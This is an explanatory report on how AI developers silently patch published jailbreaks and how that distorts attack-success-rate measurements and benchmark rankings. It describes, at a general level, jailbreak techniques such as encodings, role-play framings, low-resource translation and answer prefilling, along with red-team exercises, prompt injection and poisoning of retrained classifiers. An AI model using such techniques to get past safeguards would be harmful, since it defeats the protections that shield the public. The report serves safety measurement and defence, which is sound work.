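# Silent patching of published jailbreaks and what it hides from safety measurement

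## Jailbreaks, patches and attack success rates

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards its developer uses to stop it from helping with harmful requests. People have shared jailbreaks openly since ChatGPT's first weeks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can block it without telling anyone. An outsider who then finds that the published prompt no longer works cannot tell whether the model has become safer or the developer has blocked only that prompt. A safety test that reuses the prompt records an improvement in both cases.

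### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak usually takes a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly and changes the wording or the setting so that the model answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as transforming a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′ that contains the same request. The transformation might add a sentence at the end or encode the request. Because the transformation is separate from the request, an attacker can try it on other requests too. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a wide range of requests and narrow if it works for a few.

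*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about its model Claude Fable 5, distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak brings out one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one opens a whole class of them.

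Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new family of models, explains why in the case of cyberattacks. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker has to do much more work.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons, which means 54 of 72. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for Claude models, requires highly detailed answers to every target question. A jailbreak that succeeds on 60 of 72 requests would meet only the first standard,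 so "nobody has found a universal jailbreak" means little unless the threshold is given. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which breadth is a matter of degree.

### What a request passes through

A request to a commercial service passes through several systems, and the developer can change any of them, so "jailbreaking a model" can involve more than the model itself.

An input classifier usually comes first. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

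A request that gets through reaches the model together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model weighs more heavily than the user's. OpenAI uses the system prompt, for example, to set out when a model that operates a computer must ask the user for confirmation. One advantage, according to the company, is that it can rewrite such a policy quickly when a problem turns up.

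The model then writes an answer, or declines because it was trained to. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

Output classifiers screen what the model has written. OpenAI's version screens prompts as well as answers, in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model compares those with a list of threats. On a deliberately difficult test set, the two stages together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. An attacker who gets past the model's own training therefore still has some chance of getting past these filters.

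Account monitoring works over days and weeks. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that show signs of misuse. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Monitoring can also change how a model responds to a user. *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers OpenAI's preparations for the later model GPT-6 Astra, describes a model that refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. The same prompt could therefore fail for a researcher who has spent a week testing jailbreaks but work for a new customer, even without a patch.

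An outside tester can see that a model refused, but not whether the refusal came from its training, a new line in the system prompt, a filter or a flag on the account. Developers often test one of these layers alone. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, are for the main model without the safeguards that surround it in production, whereas an outsider's test of the public service includes all of them. Two figures published under the same model name may therefore describe quite different systems.

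### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer according to a specified judge. The rate depends on the choice of harmful requests, jailbreak, number of attempts and judge. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model.

Suppose a tester inserts four harmful requests, one at a time, into the same jailbreak prompt and sends each version five times. The judge finds three harmful answers to request A, one to B, one to C and none to D. Five of the twenty answers are harmful, so the attack success rate is 25%. If the tester instead counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer, the rate is three out of four, or 75%. The developer then changes something, and the tester repeats the test and gets one harmful answer, to request A. The rate has dropped from 25% to 5% when counted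 by answers, and from 75% to 25% when counted by requests.

Both ways of counting are in use. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, the rate is a share of answers, and readers are to set it beside the share of harmful answers that the model gives when nobody uses a jailbreak at all. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count requests, and they show how much then depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

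1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in ninety attempts is about 60%, so a prompt said to "no longer work" after one failed try may still work for someone who keeps trying. The same study tested Llama 2, an older open model, on 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Its stricter judge counted no successes on a single try, but at least one success for half of the requests over 100 tries each, although some of the answers in the pool were incoherent or off topic.

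The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 answers the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. This is a practical problem for studying patches, because a developer may change a model so that it gives a vague, harmless reply instead of a dangerous one, and a keyword judge would still count that reply as a success.

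Stricter judges tend to make the opposite mistake and miss real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. A low attack success rate measured by such a judge after a patch probably understates how often jailbreaks still succeed.

Even with the requests, attempts and judge held fixed, a drop in one prompt's success rate is weak evidence that a model has become safer. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the description of a test from the claim that people draw from it. If a prompt succeeded 80% of the time in May and 5% in July, those figures describe the test, but "the model is safer" is a claim about the attacks that people might try. One prompt is a poor sample of those attacks, particularly if the developer has seen it.

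### Four meanings of "patched"

A patch is any change a developer makes to a model, or to the system around it, to stop a known jailbreak. It can be anything from a new filter rule to retraining. The word comes from software, where a patch often corrects an identifiable fault in the code. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is loose, since software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Because there is no faulty line of code to correct, people use "patched" for at least four different results. Distinguishing them requires testing variants, which are new prompts that use the published jailbreak's technique in different words or form.

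| What the developer has done | Published prompt | Known variants | New variants | Other techniques that exploit the same weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the exact prompt | Fails | Mostly work | Mostly work | Work |
| Blocked its known variants | Fails | Fail | Some work | Work |
| Blocked the technique | Fails | Fail | Fail | Work |
| Removed the underlying weakness | Fails | Fail | Fail | Fail |

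The column for the published prompt is the same in every row, so a tester who runs only that prompt cannot tell which of the four has happened.

Blocking an exact prompt is the smallest repair. The test cases in *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to a model's internal activity, start at this scale, with one prompt and the harmful answer that a particular model gave to it. Timm and colleagues assumed that developers patch widely circulated prompts word for word, so they took mechanisms from public jailbreaks and wrote new prompts around them. Among 1,000 random combinations, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows that in July 2026 well-known techniques still worked in new wording against two leading models. It does not show that anyone had blocked the original prompts, because the researchers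 did not run those for comparison.

Variants are harder to block because there are so many. The FAR.AI team started from 67 building blocks, including role-play framings, encodings and invented earlier turns of a conversation, and calculated that there are more than 100 million valid combinations. A developer can block the variants on its list and run them to prove that it has. But a claim to have blocked the technique also covers prompts that nobody has written yet, and it can only be supported by testing a sample of variants that the developer has not seen.

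OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 shows why this difference matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. Calling the techniques behind these jailbreaks "patched" would therefore be misleading, even if the word would be fair for the reported jailbreaks themselves.

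Removing the underlying weakness is much harder than blocking one technique. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an influential explanation by Wei and colleagues, who attributed the success of jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is that safety training generalises less widely than the training that gives a model its abilities. A model may be able to read an encoding but have seen few examples of refusing a request written in it. Teaching the model to refuse requests in that encoding addresses one technique, but the next unfamiliar format may have the same effect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so the bottom row of the table describes a research goal for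 now.

### Silent patches

A silent patch is one that a developer makes without publicly disclosing its date, target or tested reach. Outsiders need the date to know which test results came before the change. The target is the jailbreak, or type of jailbreak, that the developer meant to stop. The tested reach is the range of variants on which the developer tried the patch, which outsiders need to know to place the patch in the table above.

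The definition is close to the one *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses for a larger class of changes. The paper calls an update silent if no disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the underlying model stays the same. But a date and a version number would still leave a patch's effect unclear. For jailbreaks, it matters at least as much what the patch targets and how far its effect extends in tests.

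A developer can disclose a patch only in part. OpenAI reported that the best universal jailbreak its automated search found for GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on 0% after further mitigations. Readers can tell from this that a patch exists and roughly when OpenAI made it, but the 0% covers only that one attack, so they can't infer how well variants would work.

A patch is "silent" if the developer gives no notice of it, whatever the motive. Outsiders usually have only changed behaviour to go on, because they cannot inspect the system prompts and classifiers that a company runs in production. Abraham and Bucknall therefore limited their study to what an outside party can observe. Shen and colleagues faced the same limit when they tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. About 71% of the jailbreak prompts they had collected now succeeded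 less than a tenth of the time, and they took this as a sign of an undisclosed safeguard. When they changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. This is good evidence that whatever had changed in ChatGPT did not reach far beyond the original wording, but it cannot establish what OpenAI did or whether the company meant to hide it. General retraining could have weakened old prompts as a side effect, and a company that did build a specific filter has an ordinary security reason to keep the details from attackers. Showing an intention to conceal would require internal records or a statement from the developer, which outsiders rarely have.

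## How developers fix a reported jailbreak

Developers learn of new jailbreaks from outside researchers, government testers and their own monitoring. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company handles jailbreaks that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of this kind and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for others. It takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws to companies.

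### From report to release

The developer first tries to reproduce the jailbreak and find out which layer of safeguards failed to stop it. It then decides whether the jailbreak is serious enough to patch, since many are not. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and only 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds.

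Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Staff may raise a level, for instance when the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to patch, but they may not lower it. The level also depends on when they assess the jailbreak. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell, which would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

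When choosing a patch, Anthropic considers how severe the jailbreak is, whether it is public, how much work each possible fix would take to build, and how much the fix would disturb legitimate users. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days. A jailbreak that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months.

One reported prompt is too little to train or test most defences on, so the developer usually generates similar examples before it changes anything. After the change, it runs attacks to see whether the patch works and ordinary requests to see what else the patch blocks. It may repeat these steps many times. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK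 AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed reports from this work. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to more training for its classifiers.

Some fixes are much faster. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the model itself. This worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack was probably easier to fix because part of it used conventional software flaws.

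Developers can reuse reported prompts after release to test later models. OpenAI, for example, builds automated tests from the data of red-teaming campaigns, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. These tests use attacks that the company has already seen and had a chance to train against.

### Blocklists and similarity filters

The simplest patch is a blocklist. The developer adds the reported prompt, or a distinctive phrase from it, to a list, and the service rejects any request that matches. Engineers can add or remove an entry in minutes. An exact match stops only copies of the prompt, while a pattern that allows for small differences also stops lightly edited versions. Both fail once an attacker rewrites the distinctive part, and both can block a journalist or researcher who quotes the prompt to ask about it.

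A similarity filter converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and blocks prompts whose embeddings are too close to that of a known attack. This makes it harder for paraphrases of the attack to get through. But a translated or encoded version may still differ enough to get through, and a harmless request written in the same format as the attack may be blocked.

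### Rapid Response: training on variations of one example

The best evidence on how broadly such patches work comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which compares them with more ambitious ones. The paper starts from the view that no defence will stop every jailbreak in advance, so it measures how much a developer can block after seeing only a few successful attacks.

They used six jailbreak techniques, including encodings, fictional or technical framings, and conversations that move gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each technique they prepared one set of attacks for the defence to learn from, a second set of the same form for testing, and a third set in an altered form. For example, the altered encoding attack used a code that was not in the first two sets. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets. The targets were GPT-4o and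 two smaller open models, all behind Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that screens incoming prompts.

The researchers call their method of generating more examples "proliferation". They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and told it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt applying it to a different harmful request. They repeated this 1,000 times for each technique. Some of the results were useless, such as one in which a request for a dangerous device had become a request for a device that warns the neighbourhood of an emergency.

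They then fed the examples, together with harmless prompts from real users, to five kinds of defence:

- Regex: a language model writes a text pattern for each attack and revises it, up to five times, until it matches the attack but no prompt in a harmless set.
- Embedding: a simple statistical classifier separates attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- Guard few-shot: the system looks up the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt and shows them to Llama Guard as examples.
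- Guard fine-tuning: the researchers retrain Llama Guard on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Defense prompt: a language model writes a short reminder of the target model's principles, which the system attaches to prompts that resemble a known attack.

Guard fine-tuning did best. With one observed example per technique, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same form and 93.6% on altered ones. Regex also cut the success rate of same-form attacks by more than 93% after one example, but it did much worse against altered ones. Testing only with same-form attacks would therefore have made both patches look strong.

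Most of the advantage of fine-tuning came from the generated variations. When the researchers retrained Llama Guard on the observed examples alone, the average attack success rate over both test sets was about 12%. With 1,000 variations per technique, it dropped to about 1.3%. The same variations only halved the rates for Regex and Embedding, and hardly lowered the rate for the defense prompt, which without them had done better than Regex and fine-tuning. The strength of the model that wrote the variations mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the success rate under fine-tuning by about 40%, though not steadily, and made little difference to the other defenses.

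Fine-tuning also increased refusals of harmless requests only slightly. The increase may be larger on other prompts, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adjusted to that collection.

This is the strongest evidence that a patch built from a single example can generalise, but the benchmark tested only variants of techniques the defence had been trained on. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising a prompt until it succeeds. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it.

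### Retrained classifiers in use

Anthropic repeated the experiment on attacks that people had made against its own classifiers. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a harder test than a random split because the later prompts include whatever the attackers had learned in the meantime. But the attackers had no chance to respond to the retrained classifier, so the success rate would probably be higher than 0.53% after a few weeks of public use.

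Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, but putting it into production could add days. The new classifier also blocked more legitimate science, with false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce them.

Later work confirmed that a classifier can do poorly against a technique it hasn't been trained on. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same prompts in three different ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. Their own classifier detects prompts unlike those in its training data and updates itself on them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack,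 while Llama Guard needed four.

Retraining can also make a classifier forget what it learned earlier, so Yang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well theirs still sorted familiar prompts after the last update. The score is high only when a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The median was 85%, compared with 80% for the best alternative. The update removes one weakness of a patch, but the classifier still can't learn from a new attack until it has been trained on an example.

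Developers can also shorten that delay by generating attacks themselves. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier on attacks from a generator that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. Interpreting that figure also requires a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. Automatic retraining also gives attackers a new target. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that corrupted jailbreak reports can make a retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss real jailbreaks, even if they affect only 1% of its training data.

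### Further training of the model

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. The developer adds attacks to the training data, rewards the model for resisting them, and releases new weights. The change works in every product that uses those weights, including ones without a filter. Retraining is slower and harder to undo than adding a filter rule, and it may alter behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak. According to *JPU* (2026), a paper on training models to resist jailbreaks, most internal defences stay fixed once the developer has built them, which leaves them open to attacks that change.

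OpenAI has published the most detailed accounts of a continuing patching process, but they concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user. The same training methods could work against both, but success against one does not prove success against the other.

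OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a patch to a web browser with a built-in AI agent. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker writes a prompt injection, a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act in response, and the attacker revises the injection before trying again. This attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's reasoning. The attacker found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on them and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model.

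OpenAI later made this a regular part of training. Its paper *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learned by playing against a group of defenders. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. It succeeded against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

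GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack, discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the model's general abilities were unaffected. The 0.05% figure comes from new scenarios, but the same attacker supplied the training attacks, so a different attacker might well find more failures. A more cautious guide to the size of the gain is the sixfold drop in failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, compared with its best model from four months earlier.

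### Instructions, interface features and accounts

A developer can also add a warning about a technique, or a rule for a type of request, to the system prompt, which is quicker to change than a model or a classifier. One sentence can in principle cover a whole technique, because the model interprets the rule instead of matching words, but the rule is also an instruction that a jailbreak can override. The closest evidence is from Peng and colleagues' experiment, where the defense prompt sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones but gained little from more examples. This is only a rough guide, because the defense prompt was attached to the user's prompt rather than placed in the system prompt.

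A developer can also remove an interface feature that jailbreaks depend on. Some services, for example, let customers write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Peng and colleagues used this feature to make sure that a language model would write variations of attacks. Withdrawing it stops every jailbreak that depends on it, whatever the wording, but no others. Customers who used the feature for ordinary purposes, such as controlling the format of an answer, also lose it.

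Developers can also fix a jailbreak by closing a route that bypasses moderation. The UK AI Security Institute found ways to get harmful content into or out of OpenAI's products without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed how those products were configured. This kind of fix can fully close a route, but the same prompt may work again if a later feature opens another one.

An account ban blocks a user with a record of suspicious requests, but it doesn't block the jailbreak prompt itself. Bans work best against people who are still developing a jailbreak, because their failed attempts add to that record. OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's testers. Towards the end of their work together, finding a universal jailbreak triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak needs few attempts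 and so leaves a much shorter record, and a banned user may return under another name.

### PatchBench and damage to harmless requests

A patch can also affect requests beyond the jailbreak it was meant to fix. *PatchBench* measures this for activation steering, in which a developer identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and strengthens it while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. The study needs access to that activity, so it covers only open models, and its results do not describe the patches that companies apply to commercial services.

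The researchers gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 and ran them on eight open models. They used a safety classifier, pairwise comparisons by an AI judge and their own reading to select the 50 clearest failures for each model, 400 in all. Each prompt had to cause a real failure in its model, because there is nothing to patch if the model already refuses the prompt.

For each failure, another language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen kept the harmful request but changed its wording, language, punctuation, capitalization or spelling. Five kept the original's structure but made the request harmless, and five used the original's alarming words in a harmless question. A good patch makes the model refuse the original and the first nineteen but still answer the other ten.

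The researchers tested four steering methods on four of the models. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts answered.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
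| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

AST, which strengthens refusal for every prompt, refused the largest share of harmful prompts on two models but answered the smallest share of harmless ones on all four. On Gemma, it refused about as many harmful prompts as AdaSteer but answered only 28.4% of harmless ones, compared with 86.7% for AdaSteer. Results for the more selective methods also varied by model. AlphaSteer reduced the share of harmless prompts answered very little on Qwen but a great deal on Llama, where the harmless prompts it refused mostly shared the structure of a harmful prompt rather than its words.

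A developer who tests only general ability can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours that Llama answered by 26.3 points.

The harmful neighbours in *PatchBench* are light rewordings, so a high score on them shows only that the repair covers close variants. Both failures printed in the paper are undisguised harmful questions, so repairs to an elaborate jailbreak might behave differently.

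### Why patches tend to be narrow

Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a filter that rarely raises false alarms can block many of them. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which are jailbreak attempts. A broad filter that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else stops 950 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. A narrow filter that catches 60% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.001% of everything else stops 600 attacks and about 100 harmless requests. The broad filter stops 350 more attacks but also blocks about 9,900 more harmless requests.

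The right choice depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

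Even a patch for one technique can flag harmless requests. The Miami Herald reported that the classifier Anthropic trained against a single reported Fable 5 technique blocks it more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms on routine coding. An Anthropic spokesperson, discussing separate Fable 5 safeguards that cover work on frontier AI models, told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers for new threats.

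Speed, computing needs and testing time also affect which fix a developer chooses. *JPU* reports that filters often slow a service down noticeably, while Anthropic describes the extra computing its own classifiers need as moderate. A developer can check a blocklist entry against recent traffic in an afternoon, but a retrained model needs a full round of safety and ability tests. While a jailbreak is circulating, the patch that is quickest and draws the fewest complaints is therefore appealing.

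Blocking the published wording can be the right first step, because copying a strong jailbreak is much easier than finding one. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The block stops people who can only copy the jailbreak, and it gives the developer time to generate variations and retrain a classifier. Anthropic relied on this kind of fast response in its 2025 safety case. It assumed that building a weapon would take dozens of questions over weeks or months, and it expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

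As Peng and colleagues point out, the argument is weaker where one answer is enough to cause serious harm, because the first successful attempt may come before any patch. The argument also depends on the second step, retraining. Adding a blocklist entry to give developers a week to retrain the model is good practice, but if they never retrain it, anyone willing to reword the prompt can still use the technique.

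## What an unannounced patch does to safety measurements

A patch that blocks published jailbreaks but leaves most rewordings of them working will lower the attack success rate on any test that reuses the published prompts. The generalization gap measures how misleading that improvement is. It is the fall in attack success rate on disclosed prompts, which are specific jailbreaks that someone has published or reported to the developer, minus the fall on held-out variants, which the developer has not seen and could not have trained against:

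generalization gap = (D₁ − D₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The gap is (D1 − D2) − (V1 − V2), where D is the success rate on disclosed prompts, V is the success rate on held-out variants, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the patch. A gap near zero means the patch weakened the variants about as much as the disclosed prompts. A large gap means most of the measured improvement applies only to prompts the developer already knew.

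### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A benchmark contains 400 jailbreak prompts, 100 of which have been disclosed. The developer patches those 100 without announcing it. A tester runs the benchmark and a held-out set of variants of the disclosed prompts before and after the patch.

| Prompts | Success rate before | Success rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 disclosed prompts | 80% | 2% | 78 points |
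| Other 300 prompts | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Whole benchmark | 50% | 30.5% | 19.5 points |
| Held-out variants of the disclosed prompts | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

The headline figure falls because successes on the benchmark drop from 200 (80 + 120) before the patch to 122 (2 + 120) after it. The success rate fell by 78 points on the disclosed prompts and 8 points on their variants, a generalization gap of 70 points, so only about a tenth of the improvement carried over to the variants. If the benchmark had contained 100 of the variants instead of the disclosed prompts, the headline figure would have fallen from 49.5% to 47.5%.

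Someone who sees only the headline figure of 30.5% cannot tell a patch from a broad improvement, because cutting every prompt's success rate by 39% would have produced the same figure.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) uses "generalization gap" for a different quantity, the difference between a safety classifier's accuracy on public prompts and its accuracy on new ones. Of the ten classifiers tested, Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but it dropped from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the classifiers' developers may have trained them on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognize, and a comparison at one point in time cannot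 separate the two explanations.

Comparing results from before and after the patch removes any initial difference in difficulty between the variants and the disclosed prompts. In the invented example, the variants' success rate is 2 points lower than that of the disclosed prompts before the patch and 68 points higher after it. The change from −2 to 68 is the 70-point gap.

### Test prompts that become training data

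A benchmark's prompts can represent attacks in general only if the developer has not treated them differently from other attacks. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its test questions leak into a model's training data, because the score can then rise without any improvement in the underlying ability. A patch can contaminate a safety benchmark even if nobody retrains the model, since adding the benchmark's prompts to a blocklist can raise the score without improving resistance to other attacks.

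People who build benchmarks collect jailbreaks from public forums, and developers watch the same forums for jailbreaks to patch. A developer may therefore patch part of a benchmark without intending to cheat or even knowing that the benchmark exists.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason. It also withholds the instructions and decision thresholds of its automated judge, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model's answers until the judge accepted them. This secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking the attacks themselves, although the benchmark keeps full records for authorized reviewers.

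Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because the consortium drew its attacks from published techniques that developers may already have patched. Its results may reflect such patching. Across the eight open models tested, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% under attack, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These three models may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for. The consortium also lists genuine robustness, errors by the judge and failure to understand the altered prompt as possible explanations. A tester could check the first explanation by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks and seeing whether the models refuse those too.

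A difference in results between a prompt and its rewording doesn't prove contamination either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how consistently models answer factual questions, found that models sometimes answer a benchmark's original wording correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. Ordinary sensitivity to wording can therefore look like contamination on any single item. Over many prompts, these differences tend to cancel out, whereas differences caused by prompt-specific patches all go in the same direction.

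### Rankings that reward narrow patches

Suppose a second developer starts with the same scores as the one in the worked example but instead makes a broad improvement that cuts every prompt's success rate by a fifth. Its headline success rate falls from 50% to 40%, which is 9.5 points worse than that of the developer that patched 100 prompts. Yet its model is harder to attack with anything other than those 100 prompts. The variants succeed 62.4% of the time against it and 70% against its rival, while the 300 other prompts succeed 32% and 40% of the time, respectively.

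Contamination can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the ranks of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from tests of general ability. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. But models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated moved sharply. If all developers train on much the same public data, their scores may rise together without changing the order. Jailbreak patches are probably closer to the deliberate case, because each developer responds to the attacks reported against its own models, at its own pace.

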